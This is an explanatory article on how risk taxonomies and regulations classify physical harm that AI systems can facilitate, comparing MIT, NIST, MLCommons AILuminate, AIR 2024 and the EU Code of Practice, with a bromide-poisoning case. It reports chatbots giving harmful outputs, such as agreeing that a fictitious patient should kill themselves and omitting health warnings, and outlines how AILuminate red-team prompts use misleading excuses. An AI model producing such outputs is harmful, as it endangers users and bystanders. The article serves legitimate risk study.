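# Severe physical harm that AI systems can facilitate: risk sources, categories and how they are weighed

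## How physical harm differs from information harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can contribute to deaths and injuries. A patient may follow bad medical advice from a chatbot, an attacker may use a chatbot to plan a bombing or work on a weapon, and a self-driving car's software may fail to recognise a pedestrian. Researchers and lawmakers usually list such outcomes alongside harms that involve no bodily injury, such as a false rumour that many people believe, a home address in the hands of a stalker, or a faked video. The two kinds of harm are harder to tell apart with language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, because their basic output is text, and an injury usually results from what somebody does after reading it.

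### The basic terms

Physical harm means human death, injury or illness, or the destruction of property or infrastructure. Information harm means harm done by content itself, such as a false claim, a leaked private fact or a deceptive message. Both terms describe outcomes, regardless of how probable they are.

Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. It does not define harm separately. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a blog post from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Leone de Castris interprets harm as covering damage to health, property and the environment as well as interference with fundamental rights. On that reading, a privacy violation and a poisoning are both harms, and the Act's definition of risk applies equally to each.

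Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and people often count it in deaths or money. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens within a stated period. The period matters because a one per cent chance per year is a much greater risk than a one per cent chance per century. The simplest way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them. Suppose one kind of accident has a 50 per cent chance each year of killing 10 people, and one kind of attack has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing 10,000. The expected toll is 5 deaths a year from the accident and 10 from the attack, although in most years the attack does not happen. The AI Act refers only to a "combination", which leaves room for a regulator to give the rare catastrophe more weight than multiplication would.

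Some philosophers of technology think this definition has too little detail to be useful. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) borrow a scheme from the study of natural disasters and split risk into hazard (the source of the potential harm), exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly they would suffer from it). When foragers photograph a mushroom and ask a chatbot whether it is edible, for example, the hazard is a wrong answer, the exposure is the number of people who ask, and the vulnerability depends on how many of them check a field guide before eating. Zanotti and colleagues point out that even a minimal hazard can mean a high risk when exposure is high, which seems relevant to any product with very many users. They offer the split as an addition to the usual definition, mainly because it shows where people could intervene.

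A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or together with others. Leone de Castris groups these sources into two levels. The first is technical and covers the data, the model, and the hardware and software around it. The second is how people use the system, which covers its degree of autonomy, the quality of human oversight, misuse, and the social setting. For the forager, poor training photographs would be a technical source, and the habit of relying on a single answer to decide what to eat would belong to the second level. An EU code of practice lists many more sources.

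In arguments about weapons, "uplift" means what a person can do with an AI system beyond what they could do with other available tools, so any statement about uplift needs a baseline, such as a search engine or a library. "Dual use" describes knowledge or technology that serves both good and bad ends. For example, an explanation of how a toxin acts on the body helps a nurse and might help a poisoner, and it is usually impossible to tell from the explanation which of them is reading it.

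### True information as a hazard

Information harm is easy to confuse with "information hazard", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its standard meaning. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately excludes false information because he considers many of the ways it hurts people obvious.

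Bostrom then separates several ways in which true information can be dangerous. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to power a bomb, which may be enough for a developer with the right preparation to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent possibility, even one already in the open literature. An adversary has countless ways of doing damage to search through, and anyone who narrows the options makes that search easier.

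If Bostrom is right about the attention hazard, selecting and ranking public facts can help an attacker, so it is not enough to defend chatbots by saying that everything they reveal is already on the internet. Bostrom does not estimate how much this helps. He says he is cataloguing possible harms without judging how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of open knowledge. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since a censored book tends to find more readers.

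An information hazard is a cause of harm, while information harm and physical harm are outcomes. Both true and false information can lead to either kind of harm, as a few invented examples show.

| | Harm that the content does itself | Physical harm that follows |
|---|---|---|
| True information | A chatbot discloses a stranger's medical record | An accurate explanation helps an attacker build a weapon |
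| False information | A fabricated news story misleads voters | A wrong answer about symptoms keeps a sick person at home |

Information hazards fill the upper row. Only the right-hand column matters for physical harm, and it contains both the expert-sounding truth and the plain mistake.

### Where dangerous information went in an early taxonomy

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first broad lists of language-model risks. Written by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, it describes 21 risks in six areas, one of which is information hazards. It uses Bostrom's definition of an information hazard and includes telling a person how to cover up a crime as an example. But the three risks it lists in that area concern secrets: leaking private information, correctly inferring private information, and leaking or inferring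 other sensitive information, such as a security weakness at NASA.

Bodily injury turns up in three different places in their scheme:

- Under Information Hazards they mention a model that truthfully answers a suicidal user's question about methods when it could have recommended a helpline. They also mention a grave diagnosis, disclosed with no one there to give support, that brings on a stress reaction such as a heart attack.
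- Under Misinformation Harms they put wrong drug dosages, wrong traffic rules that lead to a road accident, and an invented exchange in which a chatbot puts the symptoms of an aneurysm down to a hangover. In another invented exchange a chatbot cites a made-up study in favour of "physical escalation" between spouses.
- Under Malicious Uses they mention weapons, but only as computer code, which might one day help to run autonomous weapon systems.

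None of the 21 risks directly describes accurate practical help for someone who wants to poison a neighbour or build a bomb, though such help would satisfy Bostrom's definition and fit the general description of malicious use.

A year later, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) widened the gap. It kept the six areas with slightly different names, but now tied information hazards to private or sensitive data. It also replaced the heading that had covered code for "cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use" with one about cyber security threats that didn't mention weapons. Bad medical advice was still under misinformation.

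The timing and scope of the 2021 version explain most of this. The researchers wrote it between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, called it a snapshot, and left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away. A model that might wrongly tell a user that people in the UK drive on the right, as in another of their invented exchanges, was not an obvious source of weapons advice. They also labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and counted material harm from poor medical information as observed. Their evidence was a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot agreed. "Observed" here meant that a chatbot had produced a dangerous output, although nobody had been hurt.

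These choices about how to categorize harms mattered beyond DeepMind because *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* became the starting framework for *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The repository's compilers chose it because the Weidinger papers were among the most cited in their review, had been updated several times, and covered areas that also appeared in other lists, such as privacy, misinformation and malicious use.

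### Tangible and intangible harm

The framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) first divides harm into tangible and intangible. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, developed it from a year spent annotating about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and papers about AI going wrong. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and later establish definitely whether it occurred. Intangible harm has no such direct evidence, although its consequences may be visible. For example, a broken arm is tangible harm, while a child's distress at a violent video is intangible, even if the child cries.

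The distinction between tangible and intangible harm overlaps with the one between physical and information harm, but the two are not the same. CSET's tangible categories include injury and death, damage to property, infrastructure and the environment, and also financial loss. If a faked voice tricks a company into paying a fraudster, CSET records a tangible harm, even though the loss came from a deceptive message and no person or building was physically harmed. CSET classes psychological harm as intangible. Hoffmann and Frase insist that any one harm is either tangible or intangible, never both, but they allow that one can lead to the other, as when psychological harm leads to medical treatment and then to a bill. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) warns that separating direct from indirect impacts, and tangible from intangible ones,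 is harder than it first looks.

CSET's framework also requires an AI harm to be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so that crash does not count as an AI harm. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so that crash does count. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is looser, covering any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health.

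### The man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) shows how much such a test can matter. It describes a 60-year-old man with no medical or psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. Over the next day he grew more paranoid, began to see and hear things that were not there, and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

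His blood tests seemed to show far too much chloride, but the usual laboratory method can register bromide, a chemical relative, as chloride. After talking to poison-control specialists, the doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide salts. A dedicated test later found a bromide level more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

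As he recovered, the man said he had read about the bad effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, he replaced his salt with a bromide salt he got online and used it for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after his discharge he was stable without medication.

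The doctors could establish the poisoning beyond reasonable doubt, but they had no access to the chatbot conversation and wrote that they would never know with certainty what it contained. They could only infer from the dates that the patient had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. The patient said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors add was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

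That experiment makes the patient's story plausible, but it does not establish what the chatbot told him, because answers vary from one occasion to the next and depend on what the user has typed before, as the doctors acknowledge. At least two versions of events remain possible. The chatbot may have recommended eating bromide, which would be misinformation. Or it may have made a correct statement about chemistry or cleaning that the man applied to his diet, in which case the failure was the missing warning. Weidinger and colleagues allowed for this second version in 2021 when they wrote that information need not be strictly false to produce a harmful false belief. Only the second version, in which the information was true, is an information hazard under Bostrom's definition.

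The missing log also makes it hard to apply CSET's causal test, which depends on whether the man would have stayed healthy if ChatGPT had answered differently. He had his own theory about chloride and easy access to online sellers, so he might have found bromide another way. He also distilled his own water at home. In Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), the psychiatrist Packer thinks any psychiatrist would ask about earlier, undiagnosed paranoid tendencies or an unhealthy fixation on pure food, though bromism can cause such symptoms in people who have neither. Packer also lists poisonings that involved no AI, including that of a man who drank many bottles of an old stomach remedy. Packer criticizes sensational headlines but states as fact that AI recommended the swap, which the doctors who treated the man would not assert.

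When Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* appeared in August 2025, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which the service is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A later Live Science article, *Diagnostic dilemma*, reports that the company had also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses that depart from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. The case probably falls under this term despite OpenAI's disclaimer, because asking a chatbot about diet is highly predictable.

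### Five proposed differences

We can test some apparent differences between physical harm and information harm against that case. Each difference holds often enough to be useful but has exceptions.

**A chatbot's text usually leads to physical injury only if a person acts on it**, by eating, mixing or building something or by attacking someone. That person may have second thoughts, or someone else may step in, whereas disclosing a private fact does harm immediately. But many AI systems do more than produce text. For example, Hoffmann and Frase count the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, among incidents that implicated an algorithmic system. The heart attack after a badly delivered diagnosis also needs no action by the patient. And plenty of information harm does depend on action. The reader of a scam email, for instance, loses no money until they send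 it.

**Materials and skill are needed.** This is the main reason to doubt that a chatbot can turn an ordinary person into a bomb-maker or a poisoner, since instructions are not enough without the physical materials and the ability to use them. The argument is much weaker for everyday injuries than for elaborate weapons. The man in the bromide case needed little more than an internet connection, and the imaginary patient with an aneurysm needs nothing, because the harm comes from staying at home. Skill also varies, and Bostrom's well-prepared developer may lack only the idea. Information harm can take effort too. Weidinger and colleagues noted that a language model alone may not be enough for the malicious uses they considered, including disinformation campaigns, and that someone may first have to build a more specialised tool around it.

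**Injury is often irreversible**, and death always is. This is the best argument for preventing physical harm instead of compensating for it later. But the bromide patient recovered, and his doctors describe the condition as potentially completely reversible with treatment. Information harm can also be irreversible, since a leaked secret can't be made secret again. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires disruption of critical infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible, while harm to a person's health need only be serious.

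**The victims are often third parties.** A bystander at a bombing never used the chatbot, accepted its terms of service or had a chance to double-check its answers. This seems morally important, and it weakens any defence that rests on users taking responsibility for themselves. But whether the victim is a third party doesn't reliably separate physical harm from information harm. The person with the leaked address and the woman in a deepfake pornographic video are third parties to an information harm, while in the bromide case the user was the victim. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes another user who was harmed, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. Her case is also hard to classify. Psychosis is an illness, which would make it physical harm, but CSET would class psychological harm as intangible.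 Pierre and colleagues add that it is unclear to what extent such reports show new psychosis or existing problems getting worse.

Deaths can be counted, and CSET's annotators agreed about them more consistently than about any other harm. They disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case they discussed, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match followed the referee's bald head instead of the ball, which raised the question of whether the fans had been harmed or only disappointed. Counting deaths avoids that kind of dispute but doesn't establish what caused them. The bromide case shows that doctors can measure an injury precisely and still not know how much of it to attribute to a chatbot. Financial losses can also be counted, including money lost to deceptive messages.

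The counts depend on what reaches the news. More than 99 per cent of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English in March 2023, and Hoffmann and Frase expect it to miss incidents not reported in English and to favour newsworthy ones. Their framework left severity for later work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has since added a five-level severity scale, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm, which are based largely on CSET's categories. A language model assigns the ratings from reports of past incidents. An attack that has never taken place has no reports to rate, so its likelihood must be estimated from other evidence.

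## Explosives, poisons and attacks in four published risk lists

Risk lists usually include both harms that have already happened and attacks that nobody has carried out. Four published lists classify bombs, poisons and attacks in different ways. They come from a group led from MIT, a US government agency, an industry consortium, and researchers who read through the rules of governments and AI companies. All four also cover other kinds of harm, such as privacy violations.

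### A list of lists

*The AI risk repository* draws all its entries from other people's lists. Its compilers, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, searched in April 2024 for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks, excluding those about a single sector or kind of risk. Their searches and early expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers, using software that puts the most promising records first, screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, read 91 in full and kept 43. Later expert recommendations added 31 more, bringing the total to 74 in the March 2026 version.

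The compilers copied the categories and subcategories of risk from these documents in their original wording, which gave 1,725 entries. They then sorted the entries by cause and by kind of hazard or harm. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after the system goes into use. The kinds of hazard or harm are grouped into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

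The team built the scheme of domains by trying to fit the entries into the six areas of the 2022 Weidinger taxonomy. When entries did not fit, the team changed or added a category, then tried again with more entries. The entries that most often did not fit concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or weak governance.

Coders placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87 per cent) in the final scheme. The other 219 either lacked the necessary detail or did not describe a risk, like the entry that read only "Governance - Regulation". The 87 per cent is the share of entries that could be classified, not an accuracy rate. One person coded each entry, consulting the team where needed, and the compilers have not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

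Most of the material on weapons is in subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", part of the domain on malicious actors and misuse. (The subdomain is numbered 4.3 on the MIT AI Risk Repository's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*) The subdomain covers people who use AI to write malicious software, to develop new weapons or improve existing ones, or to cause mass harm with weapons. Its examples are lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets without human oversight, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. A longer description adds armed drones, terrorism and attacks on national power grids.

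This category is very wide. Cheap malware and a nerve-gas attack fall under the same number, and the compilers don't say how many victims make a harm a "mass" harm. The longer description also overstates one of its examples. According to the description, a small pharmaceutical company used AI in 2022 to "develop 40,000 chemical nerve agents" in less than six hours, but the company only generated designs for molecules on a computer.

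Weapons also come up in subdomain 7.2, on AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities, part of the domain about the safety and failures of the systems themselves. Coders may have put an entry about a model that could help develop a weapon there even if the worry is that a criminal would use the model. They put each entry only in the subdomain that suited it best, so a count of the entries under 4.2 will miss some about weapons.

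Malicious use appears in 73 per cent of the source documents and accounts for 16 per cent of all entries, but that domain also includes disinformation, surveillance, fraud and scams. The share of documents that mention anything under subdomain 4.2 is at most 73 per cent and probably lower, since a document that warns only about scams counts towards that figure. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains.

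### A government profile and an industry test

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, describes 12 risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and suggests actions for managing them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, wrote it for organisations that build or use these systems, drawing on public comments and a public working group. It accompanies a more general framework of 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI called for the document, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but following the document had always been voluntary. It covers only risks for which there was some evidence in July 2024 and leaves out speculation about more advanced systems.

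The first entry on NIST's list is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. It covers easier access to harmful information or design capabilities for such weapons "or other dangerous materials or agents". A draft called the category "CBRN Information", and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) commented that NIST should replace "Information" with "Capabilities", treat the four kinds of weapon separately, or do both. The final text uses both words and keeps the four kinds of weapon in one category.

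The extra noun matters because some specialised AI systems, trained on scientific data, help design molecules or biological agents, and can add to what a user can do without explaining anything in words. Grouping the four kinds of weapon together is harder to defend, because NIST supports the category with research on biological attacks and remarks on chemical and biological agents, but says nothing specific about radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST reported that language models had given minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine gives, but that finding dates from mid-2024 or earlier and concerns models that are now long out of date.

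Other violence comes under "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", which includes recommendations to self-harm or to break the law. NIST notes that some models have produced usable instructions for dangerous behaviour. In a footnote, it suggests one way to group the 12 risks, with CBRN under misuse by humans and "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" under malfunction. The malfunction label fits a chatbot that urges violence on a user who never asked for it, but it fits badly when a user seeks help with a shooting, since that is also misuse. NIST adds that some risks belong to more than one group.

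MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project for measuring the speed of AI hardware and software, needed a list of hazards for testing chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting list of 12 hazard categories. A working group open to anyone, but made up mainly of researchers and engineers, chose the categories by consensus. Heather Frase, one of the paper's main authors, also co-wrote CSET's framework for AI harm.

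Outside suppliers wrote the test's 24,000 prompts, half for a practice set and half for a confidential official set, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who adds a misleading excuse. The chatbot answers each prompt once, and a panel of AI models judges whether the answer breaks the rule for that hazard. The chatbot then receives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a scale from Poor to Excellent.

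The rules on crimes and weapons allow a chatbot to describe them or give facts about them, but not to "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. It may share general knowledge that a search engine would supply, unless the user shows malicious intent. Ghosh and colleagues add that a chatbot can go beyond common knowledge by turning available information into a plan of action. This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard.

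The 12 hazards are divided into physical, nonphysical and contextual groups, and some of the placements are odd. The physical group covers violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation. Arson and illegal firearm manufacture are classed as nonviolent crimes and so fall in the nonphysical group, whose hazards are supposedly unlikely to cause physical harm. Health advice is a contextual hazard, and testers can leave out contextual hazards that don't matter for a product. If a chatbot did advise the man in the bromide case to replace his table salt, its answer would fall under health advice. Annotators would check whether the answer contained a disclaimer, but not whether it was true.

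These categories classify text, and Ghosh and colleagues state that they were not developed to assess the risk of actual harm. A grade of Excellent for indiscriminate weapons means that a chatbot rarely gave unacceptable answers to one set of standalone questions, most of them fairly simple. Estimating the chance of an attack would also require knowing who is asking, what else they have, and whether the answers would work.

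### A list made from rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* takes its categories from government and company policies. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, several other American universities and the company Virtue AI collected eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Baidu. The company policies set out what customers may not do with a model.

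The team read every line of the documents, noted each risk mentioned explicitly, and merged different wordings of the same idea. They avoided language models because a model might have invented categories. They then sorted the risks into four levels, with 4 headings at the top, followed by 16 groups, 45 smaller groups and 314 specific risks. The list was meant to let people compare rules across countries and companies and to give safety testers a common set of terms.

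*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the list as the basis for a safety test. It includes all 314 risks, with separate entries for guns, for explosives and dangerous materials, and for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The version presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, *AIR-BENCH 2024*, has 5,694 prompts across the categories.

The list's 314 risks vary in their level of detail, so the number of entries under a heading depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided it. They produced 72 of the risks by pairing privacy violations with types of sensitive data, and another 60 by pairing discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics such as race, age and caste. These 132 combinations make up 42 per cent of the total. The researchers did not divide weapons this way, although they could easily have paired each weapon with acquiring, building and using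 it.

The choice of documents also affects what the list contains about catastrophic weapons. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* leaves out the policies under which companies track a model's capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattack and decide whether it is safe to release. The researchers wanted legal prohibitions that they could compare with binding government rules. The reason is sensible, but the exclusion removes the company documents most directly concerned with whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

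### Eight kinds of harm side by side

The table compares the four lists. "Named" means that a list's wording or examples mention the category directly, and "implied" means that a broader entry about a similar harm would cover it. A general reference to illegal activity does not count as "implied", because it would cover nearly everything.

| | MIT repository | NIST | AILuminate | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
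| Explosives | Named, high-yield only | Implied (dangerous materials) | Named, high-yield only | Named |
| Chemical agents and poisons | Chemical weapons named, other poisons implied | Chemical weapons named, other poisons implied | Chemical weapons named, other poisons implied | Chemical weapons named, other poisons implied |
| Biological agents | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Radiological and nuclear material | Named | Named | Named | Named |
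| Conventional arms | Autonomous weapons named, guns implied | Absent | Firearms named | Guns named |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Named (power grids) | Implied (cyberattacks) | Implied (terrorism, hacking) | Named |
| Violence against individuals | Implied (violent content) | Implied (violent content) | Named (murder, assault) | Named |
| Self-harm | Implied (unsafe content) | Named | Named | Named |

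Some of these judgements are debatable, especially where a list uses a phrase as loose as "dangerous materials", but the general pattern seems fairly reliable. The lists agree on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are among the hardest for an individual to obtain, and differ over small bombs, guns and everyday poisons, which are much easier to get.

### Explosives and the letter E

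The four lists differ on whether they group explosives with weapons of mass destruction. NIST uses the category CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which leaves explosives out, as does the EU's code of practice for one of its four named systemic risks. The longer form, CBRNE, adds explosives. The MIT repository and AILuminate include them, but only "high-yield" ones, so lower-yield bombs still fall outside the category.

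Neither definition specifies how powerful a high-yield explosive has to be. Ghosh and colleagues give cluster munitions as their example. These weapons are indiscriminate mostly because they scatter many small bomblets over a wide area and leave some unexploded, which suggests that MLCommons is concerned with whom a weapon hits as much as with the size of the blast. A large truck bomb in a crowded street would presumably qualify by either measure, but a small homemade bomb left outside one person's house probably would not.

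The lists can still cover a small bomb, but under different categories. In AILuminate, help with building one would count as enabling a violent crime if the conversation pointed to an attack. Without any sign of an intended victim, it would look more like a weapons offence, which AILuminate treats as a nonviolent crime. In AIR 2024, the bomb would fall under explosives, because that entry has no minimum size. Under NIST's scheme, a reader would have to decide whether "other dangerous materials or agents" includes explosives.

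One reason to leave explosives out is that mining and demolition companies use them every day. Another is that a conventional bomb can't spread from person to person as an infectious agent can. But attackers use explosives often, which is a reason to include them. Either choice works as long as people state it. Adding up results across lists can be misleading, though, because a low number of "CBRN incidents" doesn't rule out a high number of bombings.

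*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which contains an earlier version of the AILuminate categories, also separates making a weapon from using one. An answer belongs under CBRNE if it helps with or encourages creating an indiscriminate weapon, but counts as a violent crime if it encourages somebody to use such a weapon, even a nuclear bomb.

### A poisoning with one victim

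Poison raises a different problem, because the same act can be both a murder and a chemical attack. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died soon afterwards. This attack would fall under chemical weapons in a list organized by substance, but with other murders in a list organized by number of victims.

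Most poisonings are easier to classify by substance, since few involve a nerve agent. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to kill a relative with a household product. Ghosh and colleagues list murder under violent crimes and give nerve gas as their example of a chemical weapon, so this request would fall under violent crimes. In AIR 2024, it could fall under either violent acts or dangerous materials. NIST's "dangerous materials or agents" could also cover the product, although a reader might not look for a family murder under a heading about CBRN weapons.

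The MIT repository has no obvious place for help with physically harming a single victim. Subdomain 4.2 covers mass harm and political or strategic advantage. Subdomain 1.2 covers exposure to toxic content, including unsafe advice and content about violence or illegal acts. It is probably the best fit, though it was designed for offensive and upsetting material. The Weidinger list of 2021 had the same gap, which the repository fills for weapons of mass destruction but largely leaves open for harm to one person.

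An accidental poisoning needs yet another category, because a user who swallows something harmful on a chatbot's wrong advice involves no crime and no weapon. The repository lists this under false or misleading information, with the example of an answer about medical drugs that leads a consumer to harm themselves. In NIST's list it could be "confabulation", the term for false content that a system states confidently. Three poisonings with the same substance and the same injury could therefore fall into three categories, depending on what the people involved meant to do.

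How much this matters depends on what the list is for. In the AILuminate test, it hardly affects whether an answer passes, because annotators fail any answer that is unacceptable under at least one category and need not say which. It does affect which prompts the suppliers put into the test. Each set has 1,000 prompts on indiscriminate weapons and 1,000 on violent crimes, but the violent crimes prompts cover kidnapping, assault, child abuse and cruelty to animals as well as poisonings, so a chatbot could do badly on poisonings and still get a decent grade for the category.

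The problem is more serious for people who count incidents or design safeguards. Counting every poisoning as a chemical attack would make chemical attacks look common and mostly small, while counting them all as violent crime would hide that some poisoners had asked an AI system for help with chemistry. A company that applies its strictest filters only to chemical weapons may let through a question about a common poison, even if that poison would be just as deadly to the victim.

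### Whether repetition shows importance

Biological weapons appear in all four lists, but the lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the risk is serious than four separate judgments would be. The 74 documents behind *The AI risk repository* include NIST's profile, AIR 2024, and both the early and the later version of the MLCommons categories. They also include three papers with Weidinger as first author, among them the one behind the repository's own scheme. When the compilers report the share of documents that mention a domain, they count closely related documents separately.

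*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), a paper about making language models safer, has 12 hazard categories that also mainly follow those of MLCommons. Its example of a biological weapon is anthrax, as in the 2024 and 2025 MLCommons versions. Its category for weapons of mass destruction is broader, covering acquiring and using them as well as creating them. The paper's mention of anthrax is not fresh evidence that experts worry about it, because MLCommons had chosen the same example two years earlier.

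Copying can still be useful. MLCommons wanted industry, universities and regulators to adopt a common set of hazards, and test results are only comparable if people use the same categories. The repository also excluded documents that discussed existing frameworks without proposing one, which removes the most obvious duplicates. People may borrow a category because they have looked at the evidence and agree with it, but the list alone doesn't show whether they did that or borrowed it for convenience.

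AIR 2024 provides a partial check, because its categories come from government rules and company policies rather than earlier academic lists. It suggests that the most dangerous categories are not always the most often mentioned, since weapons do not rank near the top. AIR 2024 groups the company documents into 13 sets, and all 13 mention privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment and other unlawful activities. Twelve mention celebrating suffering, monetised sexual content and child sexual abuse. No weapons category is among these seven, or among the risks found in the rules of all three governments.

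A usage policy probably reflects what customers often try to do and what could get the company into legal trouble, rather than a belief that harassment is more dangerous than a biological weapon. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* also records that OpenAI's 2024 usage policies dropped the category of military and warfare, possibly because of a change in focus or legal strategy, and not because warfare had become less deadly.

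A broader set of rules shows a similar pattern. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate the documents in AGORA, a CSET collection of material on AI governance, against the 24 subdomains. The five covered most often were security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm was not among them, although experts put it among the five risks with the highest potential for catastrophe, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

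How often a category appears is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it is. It depends more on what the writers needed the list for and which earlier lists they had read. The repository's compilers acknowledge that their count is limited because they did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and they call for others to do so. A category's absence is also weak evidence. NIST left out risks that lacked evidence in 2024, and the AIR team set aside the policies in which companies track biological capabilities, so a category may be missing from either list only because of a rule about what to include.

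## What the EU Code of Practice counts as a source of risk

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Union published in July 2025, names four large-scale risks. It also lists 37 features of AI models, and of the conditions in which people use them, that could give rise to such risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues call these features "systemic risk sources" in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

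### Who has to follow it

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about what these duties involve in practice, as CSET (2025) pointed out when the Code appeared, and the chapter supplies the details.

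The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones.

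Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, two large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that they do. According to the Code's own list of objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so CSET's statement that signatories get a "presumption of conformity" is too strong.

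The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Office could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

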